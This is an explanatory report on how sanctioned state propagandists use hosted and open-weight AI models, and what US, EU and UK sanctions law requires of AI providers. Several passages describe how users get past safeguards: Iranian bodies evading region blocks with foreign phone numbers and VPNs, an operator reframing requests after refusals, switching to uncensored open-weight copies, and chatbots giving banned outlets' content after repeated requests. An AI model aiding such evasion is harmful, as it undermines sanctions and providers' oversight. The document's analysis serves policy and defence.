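# State propagandists under sanctions and their use of commercial and open AI models

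## Background: sanctions, state propaganda and the two kinds of AI model

Several governments under economic sanctions run broadcasters, news agencies and cultural institutes that produce propaganda, and their staff now use generative AI to write, translate and plan it. American companies make many of the best-known models, and US law largely forbids them to deal with such customers. Other capable models are free for anyone to download. The effect of restricting access therefore depends heavily on which kind of model a propagandist uses.

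An employee of a Russian state broadcaster might want to turn a newswire item into a Spanish article with every sign of its Russian origin removed. She could try a hosted model, which runs on the servers of its provider (the company that offers it) or of a cloud company, and which customers reach through an account. She has to register, and her connection reveals an internet address, so the provider can refuse her access before she sends a request. If she gets in, her request reaches the company's machines as readable text. Software can flag it, and the model can decline it. Staff can work out who she is, close the account, and warn other companies and governments.

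Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's model Claude, describes a nearly identical case. Four account holders used Claude to edit material that ended up on the Russian state outlets Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed identifying details to industry and research partners. The company could not see where the text went after it left Claude, so it had to look for the published articles in public, with help from other firms' data.

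Suppose she sends the same request to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its "weights") the developer has published as a file that anyone can run and alter. She downloads it once and runs it on a machine her employer controls, which is called self-hosting. The model may still decline, because the training that makes it refuse comes inside the file, but she can rephrase the request as often as she likes or switch to an uncensored model, a copy that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. The developer cannot see her requests and has no account to close, so the first outsider who could notice her work is a reader of the finished article. The developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, as *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out, but nobody can recall a published file.

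Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them. A propagandist who rents a model this way has an account with the host, which can see the requests even though the original developer cannot. A model can therefore be both open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights, and hosted, meaning that it runs on a company's servers.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that no existing safeguard gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. Users who go without a hosted model may not give up much. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching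 up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the British government's AI testing institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skills. The lag probably matters less for rewriting news copy, which is much easier.

### Sanctions and export controls

Sanctions are legal prohibitions on dealing with particular people, organisations or places. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them in the United States.

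The most targeted form of sanctions works through lists, such as OFAC's Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. When OFAC adds a person or company, every American who holds that party's property must freeze it and report it within ten business days, and Americans generally may not deal with that party at all. Under this measure, called blocking, the owner keeps title to the property but cannot use it. Blocking also applies to some unlisted companies because listed parties own them.

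OFAC can also block a whole government, which generally includes its agencies and any companies it owns or controls. Other programmes are broader and prohibit most dealings with a territory and everyone in it. In October 2026 OFAC named Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics as the places under such programmes. Russia is not under a general embargo, although American rules forbid certain categories of trade with it and block many Russian persons and companies. A bookshop in Perm is therefore not sanctioned merely because it is Russian, but a listed broadcaster in Moscow is sanctioned, along with its bureau abroad.

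"Sanctioned entity" here means any person, company or state body with which a sanctions law forbids dealings, whether because it is on a list, listed parties own it, or it belongs to a blocked government. US sanctions bind American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, everyone inside the United States, and companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. Foreigners can also break the rules, for instance by causing an American company to violate them. Some programmes exempt "information or informational materials", which is relevant to news.

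Export controls are a separate body of law from sanctions, and start from what is being exported rather than who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the main regime, and its *Part 734* sets out which goods, software and technology fall under it. An exporter first works out which regulation and control-list entry cover the item, which Berkeley Lab's *Classification of Technology* calls "export classification", and then whether the sale needs a licence. Some items subject to the regulations need no licence. An item outside BIS's rules may instead fall under the Treasury's.

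The BIS regulations do not cover published information and software. Model weights on a public download site appear to fall within that exclusion. Access to a hosted model, however, is a service to a customer, so sanctions law applies when the customer is a sanctioned entity.

### Three groups of users

Discussions of "blocking the propagandists" tend to run together three groups of people whom the law and the providers treat differently.

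Sanctions status is clearest for the outlets in Anthropic's Russian case, which Anthropic itself describes as sanctioned. The people using the models were a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, an employee of a state-owned outlet, and contractors or others who hid whom they worked for. An employer's presence on a sanctions list does not show whether any of these individuals is also listed.

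A much larger group is everyone in an unsupported region, a country where a provider does not offer its service. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, for students as well as officials. For an American company, the embargo explains most of that decision, but a provider can also exclude a country that is not under embargo, for reasons of security, politics or cost. Three Iranian propaganda bodies got around Anthropic's block by using foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from. One of them, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, belongs to a government ministry.

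Some state-linked actors are not named on any sanctions list. Anthropic removed an account that it tied, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and wrote testimony for others to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. None of OFAC's broad territorial programmes covers the Emirates, and Anthropic cited no listing of the people involved. Their conduct gave grounds for removal, but a compliance officer checking names against a sanctions list would have had no reason to stop them.

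These groups overlap. The official at the Iranian ministry belongs to all of them except the last, since he works for the government of an embargoed country and is inside a blocked region. An Iranian student is in an unsupported region but has no part in propaganda. A Sputnik contractor may live in a country where every provider does business, and OFAC notes that sanctioned persons can be anywhere in the world. One of Anthropic's Russian cases concerned a man whom a block on connections from Russia would not have affected, because he was in Bangui, in the Central African Republic. The company linked him to an influence unit reportedly under Russian foreign intelligence.

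An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. It need not be run by a state. Anthropic found one, run by a French advertising agency through about 70 invented news sites, that changed its politics to suit whoever was paying. The company found no evidence that any government directed it. State media can also produce propaganda openly, as RT does when it publishes a bulletin under its own logo. The same text becomes part of an influence operation when it reappears on a Telegram channel that poses as a local commentator. The Russian users of Claude produced both open and covert propaganda.

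### Law, contract terms and technical blocks

Three different barriers stand between these users and a hosted model, and they fail for different reasons.

Sanctions law mainly constrains the provider. The company risks civil and sometimes criminal penalties if it serves a sanctioned entity, while a propagandist in Tehran has little to fear from the US Treasury. The law's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the provider knows its customers. It constrains the developer of an open model much less, because that developer has put the model online for download and has no customers in the ordinary sense.

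A provider's contract terms can forbid conduct that no statute prohibits, and the provider can enforce them the same day by closing the account. Anthropic's usage policy bans coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the industry's term for networks of fake accounts acting together, and it applies to a Kenyan marketer as much as to a Russian state employee. But losing an account is a light penalty. In Bangladesh, Anthropic found one man rotating through 29 accounts to evade its limits and its detection. Open-weight developers can also attach licence terms to their files, but they cannot see what a self-hosting user does and have no account to close.

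Technical blocks include filters on a connection's country of origin, phone verification, automatic detection of suspect requests, and the model's own refusals. They work without a lawyer or an investigator, but they depend on users giving some sign of who they are. The Iranian users disguised their location but then named their institutions in conversation with the model. Refusals can limit what an operator gets without making him stop. When Claude would not name real people as militants for the man in Bangui, he switched to framing that relied on anonymous sources. Refusals are the only barrier that remains in a downloaded model, and the person who downloads it can remove them.

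### Measuring how far an operation spread

Providers and investigators often grade influence operations on a six-step scale. Ben Nimmo proposed it in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, to compare operations while they are still running, using evidence that anyone can check. He explained the method again, with more examples, in a handbook for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). The grade depends on how many platforms carry the material and how many communities see it. A community is a group of like-minded people who share a news source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper.

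A Category One operation stays in one community on one platform. Nimmo's example is a network of Twitter bots that retweet only each other. A Category Two operation either spreads to several platforms but stays in one community, or spreads to several communities on one platform. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 sites and forums but was still in Category Two because hardly any real users responded. A Category Three operation reaches several communities on several platforms. The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage reached Category Three in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela began to share its posts.

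In Category Four, the material spreads beyond social media and mainstream outlets repeat it uncritically, as the Los Angeles Times did in 2017 when it embedded two tweets from a Russian troll operation in an article about Starbucks. An operation reaches Category Five when a celebrity or politician amplifies its material. Secondary Infektion jumped from Category Two to Category Five when Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presented trade documents that the operation had leaked. An operation reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence. Nimmo later narrowed the violence criterion so that a threat counts only if it is specific and the people behind it seem able to carry it out.

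A long campaign's grade can change over time. Spamouflage was at grade Two for most of its history and briefly reached Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers.

The scale measures potential impact, as Nimmo noted. An operation can be seen without succeeding, though one that goes unseen has probably failed. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would have happened anyway, and that measures of reach are only a step towards estimating it. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) says that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether they change public opinion is still an open question.

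Nimmo's scale does not suit state media well. Anthropic graded the Bangui operation at Four, largely because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. Reaching conventional media is supposed to show that an operation has broken out, but anyone who already has a station can do it easily. The grades also depend on who assigns them. Anthropic put the Iranian operations at Three because their content appeared on several platforms, through channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Nimmo's definition also requires several communities, and a set of sympathetic channels looks much like one community. On a strict reading, the evidence supports a Two.

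The scale can also miss an operation that is not aimed at a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and proposes a framework that also counts conversations with individuals and slow integration into a community. The Emirati testimony is a fair example of such an operation, since it needed to persuade only a few diplomats in one room.

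### The kinds of evidence and their weak points

Legal texts set out what a provider may not do but contain almost nothing on how often anyone breaks these rules. Companies' terms and policy pages describe intended practice, which may differ from what their staff and software actually do. In threat reports, providers describe misuse they found and accounts they banned. The companies choose which cases to include, and outsiders cannot inspect the private records behind them. Anthropic states that its examples are not typical misuse.

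Outside investigators can study operators who run their own models, as those behind CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, came to do. But these investigators work backwards from published traces and may blame the wrong party. Jackson and colleagues warn that such errors could lead governments to impose sanctions on mistaken grounds. Experiments can isolate what a model adds to a piece of propaganda, but the setting is artificial because people read what a researcher hands them. Measurements of leakage count the people or requests that get past a restriction, but they seldom show which of them, if any, are connected to a propagandist.

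## What sanctions law demands of AI providers

An American AI provider that sells a subscription to a listed broadcaster breaks the law even if it did not know who the customer was. How closely it must check its customers depends on the sanctioned country, because some American programmes cover named parties and others cover a whole government. European law goes further. It forbids providing AI services to Russian companies in general, and it forbids anyone to distribute the output of certain Russian outlets, so some chatbot answers may be unlawful.

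### Named parties and blocked governments

American sanctions on Russia and China work mainly through lists. In September 2024 the State Department imposed blocking sanctions on TV-Novosti, the parent of RT, and on Rossiya Segodnya, which runs Sputnik and RIA Novosti. At the end of that year OFAC listed the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation tied to AI-written fake news sites. An American provider may not serve any of them. But the United States has not blocked the Russian government as a whole, so a newspaper owned by a Russian region is a lawful customer unless it is listed or owned by listed parties. The United States has not blocked the Chinese government either, and many Chinese state newspapers are probably lawful customers too. Anthropic turns away companies with majority Chinese ownership under its own rule, which sanctions law does not require.

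Iran is different because a 2012 executive order blocked its entire government, including its agencies, its companies and anyone acting on its behalf. OFAC counts Iran among the programmes that block some parties without naming them. The Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, one of the Iranian bodies that used Claude, is therefore blocked even if it is on no sanctions list. A separate rule forbids Americans to export services to anyone in Iran without a licence, so the embargo also applies to students.

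A provider can also break the rules through an account that is not in a blocked party's name. An RT editor is not blocked merely because she works there, and the blocking rules would let her ask a chatbot for a recipe. But they forbid services "for the benefit of" a blocked party such as RT, so the provider would break them if she used the same account to rewrite RT's copy.

### Liability without fault

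The civil penalty clause in OFAC's regulations applies to any person who violates a sanctions rule or causes a violation (see, for example, CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 590.701*). The clause does not require knowledge or intent. OFAC treats this as strict liability, so an honest mistake is still a violation.

The maximum fine for each violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation* gives the fixed sum, which dates from January 2025. It still applies because the government shutdown left officials without the October 2025 price data they needed to calculate an increase, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. Twice the price of a $20 monthly subscription is $40, so the fixed sum would be the maximum. If OFAC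 counted each of twelve monthly payments as a violation, the maximum total would be a little over $4.5 million.

OFAC's guidelines lead to much smaller sums in ordinary cases. If the conduct was not egregious and the company did not report itself, the starting penalty for a transaction under $1,000 is $1,000, or $12,000 for that year of payments. If the company did report itself, the starting penalty is half the transaction's value, or $10 a payment here. One propagandist with a false name and a paid account is therefore a small legal risk. The risk is larger for a provider that serves many such customers, or that finds out about one and keeps serving them.

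Penalties depend heavily on what the violator knew. A person who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1,000,000 and up to 20 years in prison, according to the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, $215,988,868 for managing an investment for a Russian oligarch it knew was blocked, working through his nephew, and for failing to comply with a subpoena. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes this case alongside others that involve things like trusts, jets and investment funds, but it includes no case involving an AI company.

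Microsoft's settlement of April 2023 is probably a closer precedent. The company paid OFAC about $3 million over 1,339 apparent violations, in which its software and online services reached users in Cuba, Iran, Syria and Crimea, as well as listed Russian parties. Many of these customers bought through middlemen, so Microsoft lacked full information about who they were. Its screening also missed some names in Cyrillic and some unlisted companies owned by listed parties. AI providers also sell through cloud companies and other intermediaries, and could make the same mistakes.

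### Who counts as blocked: ownership and control

Under its 50 Percent Rule, OFAC treats a company as blocked if one or more blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company is not on the sanctions list. An AI provider that only screens names against the list can therefore miss blocked companies.

OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, even if those owners don't know each other. For example, if one blocked Russian owns 30% of a marketing firm in Belgrade and another owns 25%, the firm is blocked because their combined stake is 55%. An American provider must refuse the firm a business account, and if the firm has already paid for credits, the provider must freeze the balance and report it. A stake held through another company counts in full if blocked persons own at least half of that company, and otherwise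 does not count.

If the second owner sells part of his stake and the two holdings fall to a combined 49%, the firm is no longer automatically blocked. This is true even if the first owner still picks the director and approves the budget, because the 50 Percent Rule concerns ownership, not control. OFAC advises caution with such companies because it may list them later. The provider still may not deal with the listed owner himself, for instance by signing a contract with him.

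The March 2026 guidance makes this second case less safe than it looks. OFAC wrote that it considers "underlying practical and economic realities", not just legal form, and that a sale on paper does not end a blocked person's interest. Its warning signs include a transfer to a relative, a price that makes no commercial sense, a sale close to the date of listing, and a seller who stays involved. If the missing 6% went to the second owner's nephew the week before the listing, OFAC could well conclude that the listed parties still own 55%.

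Lawyers disagree about how much of the old 50% rule survives. The law firm Davis Polk sees a tension between the rule and the guidance, because OFAC had treated an American trust as blocked when a listed man could direct it but did not own half. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes the rule as the minimum a company must check. The guidance is mainly about property that a blocked person once held, so a firm in which listed parties never owned more than 49% is probably still outside the rule. A provider with evidence that those parties control the firm would still take a risk by serving it.

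European and British law give control more weight. Under the EU's asset freeze, officials add up the listed parties' stakes, as OFAC does, but also check whether a listed party can appoint most of the board, use the company's assets or run its business. If so, they presume that anything a supplier provides to the company reaches the listed party, unless the supplier shows otherwise. British regulations cover a company if a listed person holds more than half of it or can reasonably be expected to have most of its affairs run as he wishes. Britain does not automatically add up separate stakes, but it may when the owners act together.

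British courts have disagreed about how broadly to read the control test. In the 2023 *Mints* case, the Court of Appeal suggested that Vladimir Putin might control any company in Russia, which would have put nearly all of them under sanctions. Soon afterwards, a High Court judge declined to go that far and looked at whether someone was actually exercising control.

The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, has a separate rule. Its restrictions historically applied only to companies named on its lists, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. In September 2025 BIS extended them to any company in which parties on its Entity List or its list of military end users hold 50% or more, alone or together. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) reports that BIS modelled this rule on the Treasury's, and that it was suspended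 for all countries as part of an agreement with China. The rule was due to return automatically in November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), so the rule is not in force in December 2026.

| Rule | Listed parties own 30% and 25% | Listed parties own 49% and one of them is in control |
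|---|---|---|
| OFAC's 50 Percent Rule | Blocked | Not automatically blocked |
| EU asset freeze | Presumed covered | Presumed covered |
| UK asset freeze | Covered if the owners act together or one has control | Covered |
| BIS affiliates rule (suspended) | Covered if both are on the relevant lists | Not covered |

For AI companies, the affiliates rule mostly affects sales of chips and of unpublished software or model weights. The Treasury's rule determines whether the Belgrade firm can have a chatbot subscription.

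American law counts a company controlled by an Iranian ministry as part of Iran's government, even if the ministry owns only 49% of it. A provider that checks only for majority ownership would miss such a company.

### Is a chatbot's answer "information"?

Congress exempted trade in information from most sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for most OFAC programmes, bars the president from regulating the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The Act lists publications, films and news wire feeds among its examples. Lawyers call this exemption the Berman Amendment, after the congressman who proposed it in 1988. It allows an American newspaper to quote RT, and it probably allows an American company's chatbot to do the same.

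OFAC's exemption for informational materials excludes material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, substantive alteration of existing material, and marketing or business consulting. A chatbot's answer does not exist until the customer asks for it. Turning a RIA Novosti item into a Spanish article with no sign of its Russian origin is a substantive alteration, and planning a campaign looks a lot like consulting. On this reading, a model provider whose chatbot does this work for RT resembles a translator or copywriter hired by the outlet, and the exemption does not apply.

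The opposing argument starts with the statute, which contains none of these limits. Congress strengthened the exemption in 1994 because it thought the Treasury had read it too narrowly. The statute's list of exempt materials includes news wire feeds, even though subscribers pay for stories that reporters have yet to write. In 2004, after publishers and authors sued, OFAC issued a general licence that let Americans edit and publish work by people in embargoed countries. In 2020 two federal courts halted restrictions on TikTok, partly because the app carried informational materials.

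These precedents are weaker than they appear. TikTok carried videos that its users had made, whereas a model provider's own machines produce the text. The publishing licence excludes the governments of the embargoed countries, with exceptions for bodies such as universities, so it would not cover a propaganda ministry. A provider that knowingly wrote copy for a blocked outlet would be relying on a court to strike down OFAC's regulation. The exemption fits a published model file much better, since the file already exists and is the same for everyone who downloads it.

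Iran is also covered by General License D-2, which OFAC issued in September 2022, during protests there. It authorised services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", and its examples included social media, video conferencing, e-learning platforms and automated translation, but not AI assistants. Using a chatbot to translate a message is close to the automated translation example, but having it write an essay is further away, because the model is then composing text and not carrying or translating communications. A cautious provider can reasonably conclude that the licence does not clearly cover its product.

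The licence largely excludes the Iranian government, apart from some free services open to the public. A ministry might argue that a chatbot's free tier is one of these, but it would first have to show that a general-purpose chatbot is a communications service.

### The European ban on AI services to Russia

The EU's 19th package of sanctions against Russia, adopted in October 2025, explicitly covers AI. It restricts AI services to the Russian government and Russian entities, according to *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. These services consist of "access to models or platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference". Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model, and inference means running a model to get answers, so an ordinary chatbot subscription seems to be covered. The ban has applied since 25 November 2025, according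 to Ashurst. EU companies need prior authorisation even to supply their own Russian subsidiaries, and also to provide any service to the Russian government, according to Willkie.

This is much broader than the American rules on Russia. The French company Mistral may not sell model access to the bookshop in Perm because the shop is a Russian entity, even though no sanctions list names it. OFAC's lists do not prevent an American provider from doing so. The nearest American equivalent is a ban, in force since September 2024, on supplying people in Russia with IT consultancy and with cloud services for certain business and design software. The ban does not obviously cover a general chatbot.

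The European ban has gaps. It binds companies incorporated in the EU and business done there, so it does not bind an American company that serves a Moscow customer from California. It covers entities, which may leave out a Russian freelancer. It is also unclear how the ban applies to open-weight models, which Mistral also publishes. A developer who posts a file for the whole world is hardly providing a service to one Russian company, but a regulator could interpret "access to models" broadly enough to cover it.

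Some outlets are also under an EU asset freeze, which applies wherever they are based. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on Russian media, the European Commission interprets the freeze as a ban on providing a listed outlet with internet services, content hosting or other means of obtaining funds. The ban would arguably cover a model that writes articles for a site with advertising.

The next package, dated 23 April 2026 in EUbusiness' *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), added a ban on cyber security services to Russia. It also listed four propagandists and extended the broadcasting ban to sites that mirror banned outlets, the EU's diplomatic service announced in *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*. The 21st package followed on 23 July and, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU Adopts 21st Russia Sanctions Package*, concentrated on energy, shipping, finance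 and the military industry.

### Chatbots that quote banned outlets

The broadcasting ban dates from March 2022 and covers content that reaches Europeans, whoever supplies it. Article 2f of the EU's main Russia regulation forbids operators to broadcast any content by the outlets listed in an annex, including RT's German service, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to its broadcast.

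In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) that an "operator" under the ban on RT content is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, whatever the scale and whether or not money changes hands. German prosecutors had accused three people of posting RT videos on a blog on four occasions in 2023. The blog was free to read, and two of the three had received about €60,000 in donations from its users. The court rejected the defendants' argument that the ban applied only to businesses, and one defendant's further argument that it should not cover isolated posts of negligible reach. In Germany the offence carries three months to five years in prison, and at least a year for someone acting professionally.

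A chatbot that pastes paragraphs from RT into its answers seems to fit this definition. The European Commission reads "broadcast" to include short extracts and news items online, and applies the ban to search engines. A provider could reply that its chatbot answers one person at a time and does not address the public, but the same is true of a search engine. The provider has a better argument when the chatbot only paraphrases an article or criticises it. The Commission accepts that media may use extracts to inform people objectively about what a banned outlet publishes, and a provider could argue that this also covers a chatbot that quotes RT as an example of propaganda. These questions are unsettled, partly because the court held in the same judgment that the Commission's answers are not binding.

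Ignorance is a stronger defense under EU sanctions law than under American law. The EU regulation excuses people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it. This defense is harder to use now that researchers have published several audits showing that chatbots cite Russian outlets.

The most detailed of these audits comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on NATO, peace talks, Ukrainian conscription, refugees and war crimes. For each topic, the researchers wrote a neutral question, a biased one, and a "malicious" one that demanded sources for a fixed opinion. They put the fifteen questions to each chatbot in five languages, which gave 300 answers. They used new accounts and connected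 through Spain, France, Germany and Italy.

About 18% of the answers cited a source that the researchers attributed to the Russian state. The share varied little by language, but it rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. ChatGPT cited the most such sources. Gemini cited the fewest and sometimes declined to answer a loaded question.

The 18% is not a rate of sanctions violations, because it includes sites tied to Russian intelligence agencies and covert operations, not all of which are under EU sanctions. Linking to a source also differs from quoting it, though the Commission's reading of "facilitate" may cover both. The subsamples are small, with only 75 answers per chatbot and 15 per chatbot on each topic. The figure for neutral questions is probably the best guide to what an ordinary user would see. In the malicious questions, the user generally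 claimed to be a journalist, and a real journalist might have good reason to ask for Russian sources.

OpenAI objected that part of the problem came from internet search results, not from manipulation of its model, the Odessa Journal reported. This is plausible, since chatbots look up recent events on the web, but it is a weak legal defence if the ban also covers search engines. ISD's audit, *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda*, calls for removal but also suggests that chatbots could explain to users why the EU has sanctioned a source.

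Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, ran a more direct test in June and August 2026. It asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other banned outlets by name. Three gave full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after loading a page stating that the outlet was under sanctions (Poukhli, 2026, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*). The Insider reported that Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but provided the news after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused, which RSF took as proof that compliance is technically possible.

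RSF's test bears more closely on Article 2f than ISD's, because the chatbots reproduced text from outlets that the EU has banned. But few people ask a chatbot for the latest from Sputnik, so the test shows what the software will do on request, not how often Europeans come across such material. Insight News Media estimated that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, according to Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026). Visitors outside the EU would not normally count against an American provider, but they might count against Mistral, because the Commission holds that an EU company may not help broadcast the banned channels even in other countries.

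Blocking the listed outlets' web addresses would be the simplest remedy, but Article 2f covers their content wherever it appears, and a block would miss copies on other sites. In ISD's test, ChatGPT answered questions in three languages with an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. In *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of 2,183 search results that people labelled for Russian propaganda, a blocklist scored 0.39 at identifying the propaganda, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best language model scored 0.71, but models often flagged pages that merely discussed a propaganda theme. A provider that relied on such a model would suppress some honest reporting. It would also be filtering by opinion, which the law does not require, because the ban depends on who produced the content.

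Developers can also filter earlier, when they gather training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded domains under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a group of sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into the training data of language models. This filtering reduces what a model learns from such sites, but it doesn't affect what a chatbot finds when it searches the web. Chatbots may also cite the Pravda network less than many people feared. Only two links in ISD's audit led to it, although an earlier audit of ten chatbots found them repeating its false claims in about a third of their answers.

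Britain has a narrower rule, which does not name chatbots. Since 2022, it has required social media companies, internet access providers and app stores to take reasonable steps to keep content from certain listed persons away from British users.

ISD asked the Commission in October 2025 to clarify how sanctions apply to chatbots that cite banned outlets. The Commission revised its published answers on 17 July 2026, two weeks after the CJEU's judgment, to adopt the wider meaning of "operator". The answers cover satellite capacity, bundles of television channels and music streaming, but none mentions chatbots.

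## How providers find and exclude prohibited users

American law holds a provider responsible for serving a blocked customer, but mostly leaves the company to work out who its customers are. The large providers check in stages. They block countries, ask some customers for a phone number, a payment card or a passport, train their models to refuse certain requests, and scan what people send. Investigators then study a small number of suspicious accounts, close some of them, and tell other companies what they found. The early checks are cheap and mostly concern a user's location. Evidence that someone works for a propaganda body tends to turn up much later, in how they use the model.

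### Countries, phone numbers and payment cards

OpenAI publishes lists of the countries where it supports ChatGPT and its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. It does not list the countries it excludes. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, anyone who uses the chatbot from an unlisted place, or offers it to people there, may lose their account. Anthropic limits Claude.ai to customers physically in a supported region, and it warned on its help pages in 2025 that people elsewhere might not find the app in their phone's app store.

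Providers' lists of supported countries do not match sanctions law. OpenAI supports Afghanistan, although the United States sanctions the Taliban, who govern it. It does not offer direct access in China, which is under no general American embargo. Blocking by country therefore cannot replace checking customers' names, and it also excludes many people whom an American company could lawfully serve.

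Providers check more than a user's internet address at sign-up and payment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* explains that the company uses phone verification and blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country. Anthropic told customers in 2025 that a card's billing address had to match the card's country of origin. A card is fairly good evidence of who a customer is, because a bank has usually checked the holder's identity, but free accounts do not need one. Phone checks did not stop Iranian propaganda bodies from registering for Claude with foreign numbers.

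Location checks can also block legitimate customers. OpenAI acknowledges in *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* that customers from supported countries may be unable to log in while visiting unsupported ones. The error can persist after they return home.

### Passports and company records

Anthropic has begun to verify identities, but only for a few uses of its products. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks individuals for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. Someone signing up on behalf of an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that a privacy policy effective from 8 July 2026 extended these checks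 to consumer plans but did not explain what would trigger one. OpenAI also asks for government identification "occasionally", according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, and makes no exceptions for those it asks.

A passport gives the provider a reliable name to compare with a sanctions list, but it does not show who employs the holder. The former Sputnik Moldova editor who used Claude could have passed this check with a genuine passport, unless the editor was personally on a list. A company's registration number is more useful because the provider can use it to look up the company's directors and, in some countries, its owners. Such screening can still fail, even at a large and experienced company, as Microsoft's 2023 settlement with OFAC showed.

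Providers pass some of the screening on to their customers. In the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with businesses, customers promise that neither they nor their users are in an embargoed country or on a restricted-party list, and that they will follow any know-your-customer rules that apply to them. OpenAI's *Advertising terms* require agencies to check that the advertisers they bring are real and not under sanctions. These promises give OpenAI a reason to close an account, but they do not remove its liability to OFAC.

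Middlemen weaken all these checks because the provider may know only the middleman, not the users. On 20 November 2026 OpenAI began reviewing services that connect users directly to its models, such as "routers", which send each request to one of several companies' models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that these partners must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

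### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to cover customers' ownership as well as their location. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company or organisation controlled through ownership by a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever the company or organisation operates. The ban applies whenever companies based in such places hold more than half of a customer, whether themselves or through other firms. The rule also covers customers who use Claude through a cloud company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

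Companies from China and other restricted regions had got around Anthropic's earlier terms by using subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and Anthropic wanted to close this gap. It argued that the law in those regions can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. It also feared that the subsidiaries would build products for foreign militaries or use Claude's answers to train competing models (distillation). Anthropic did not mention propaganda, though it referred to "broader authoritarian objectives".

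Anthropic's rule is much broader than OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, which counts only stakes held by blocked persons. Anthropic counts stakes held by any company headquartered in an unsupported region, so it excludes a Chinese toymaker's German subsidiary as well as a Chinese broadcaster's. Its rule is slightly narrower in that it applies only above 50 percent ownership, while OFAC's applies at 50 percent or more. An evenly split joint venture would therefore meet only OFAC's test, although Anthropic's general language about control might still cover it.

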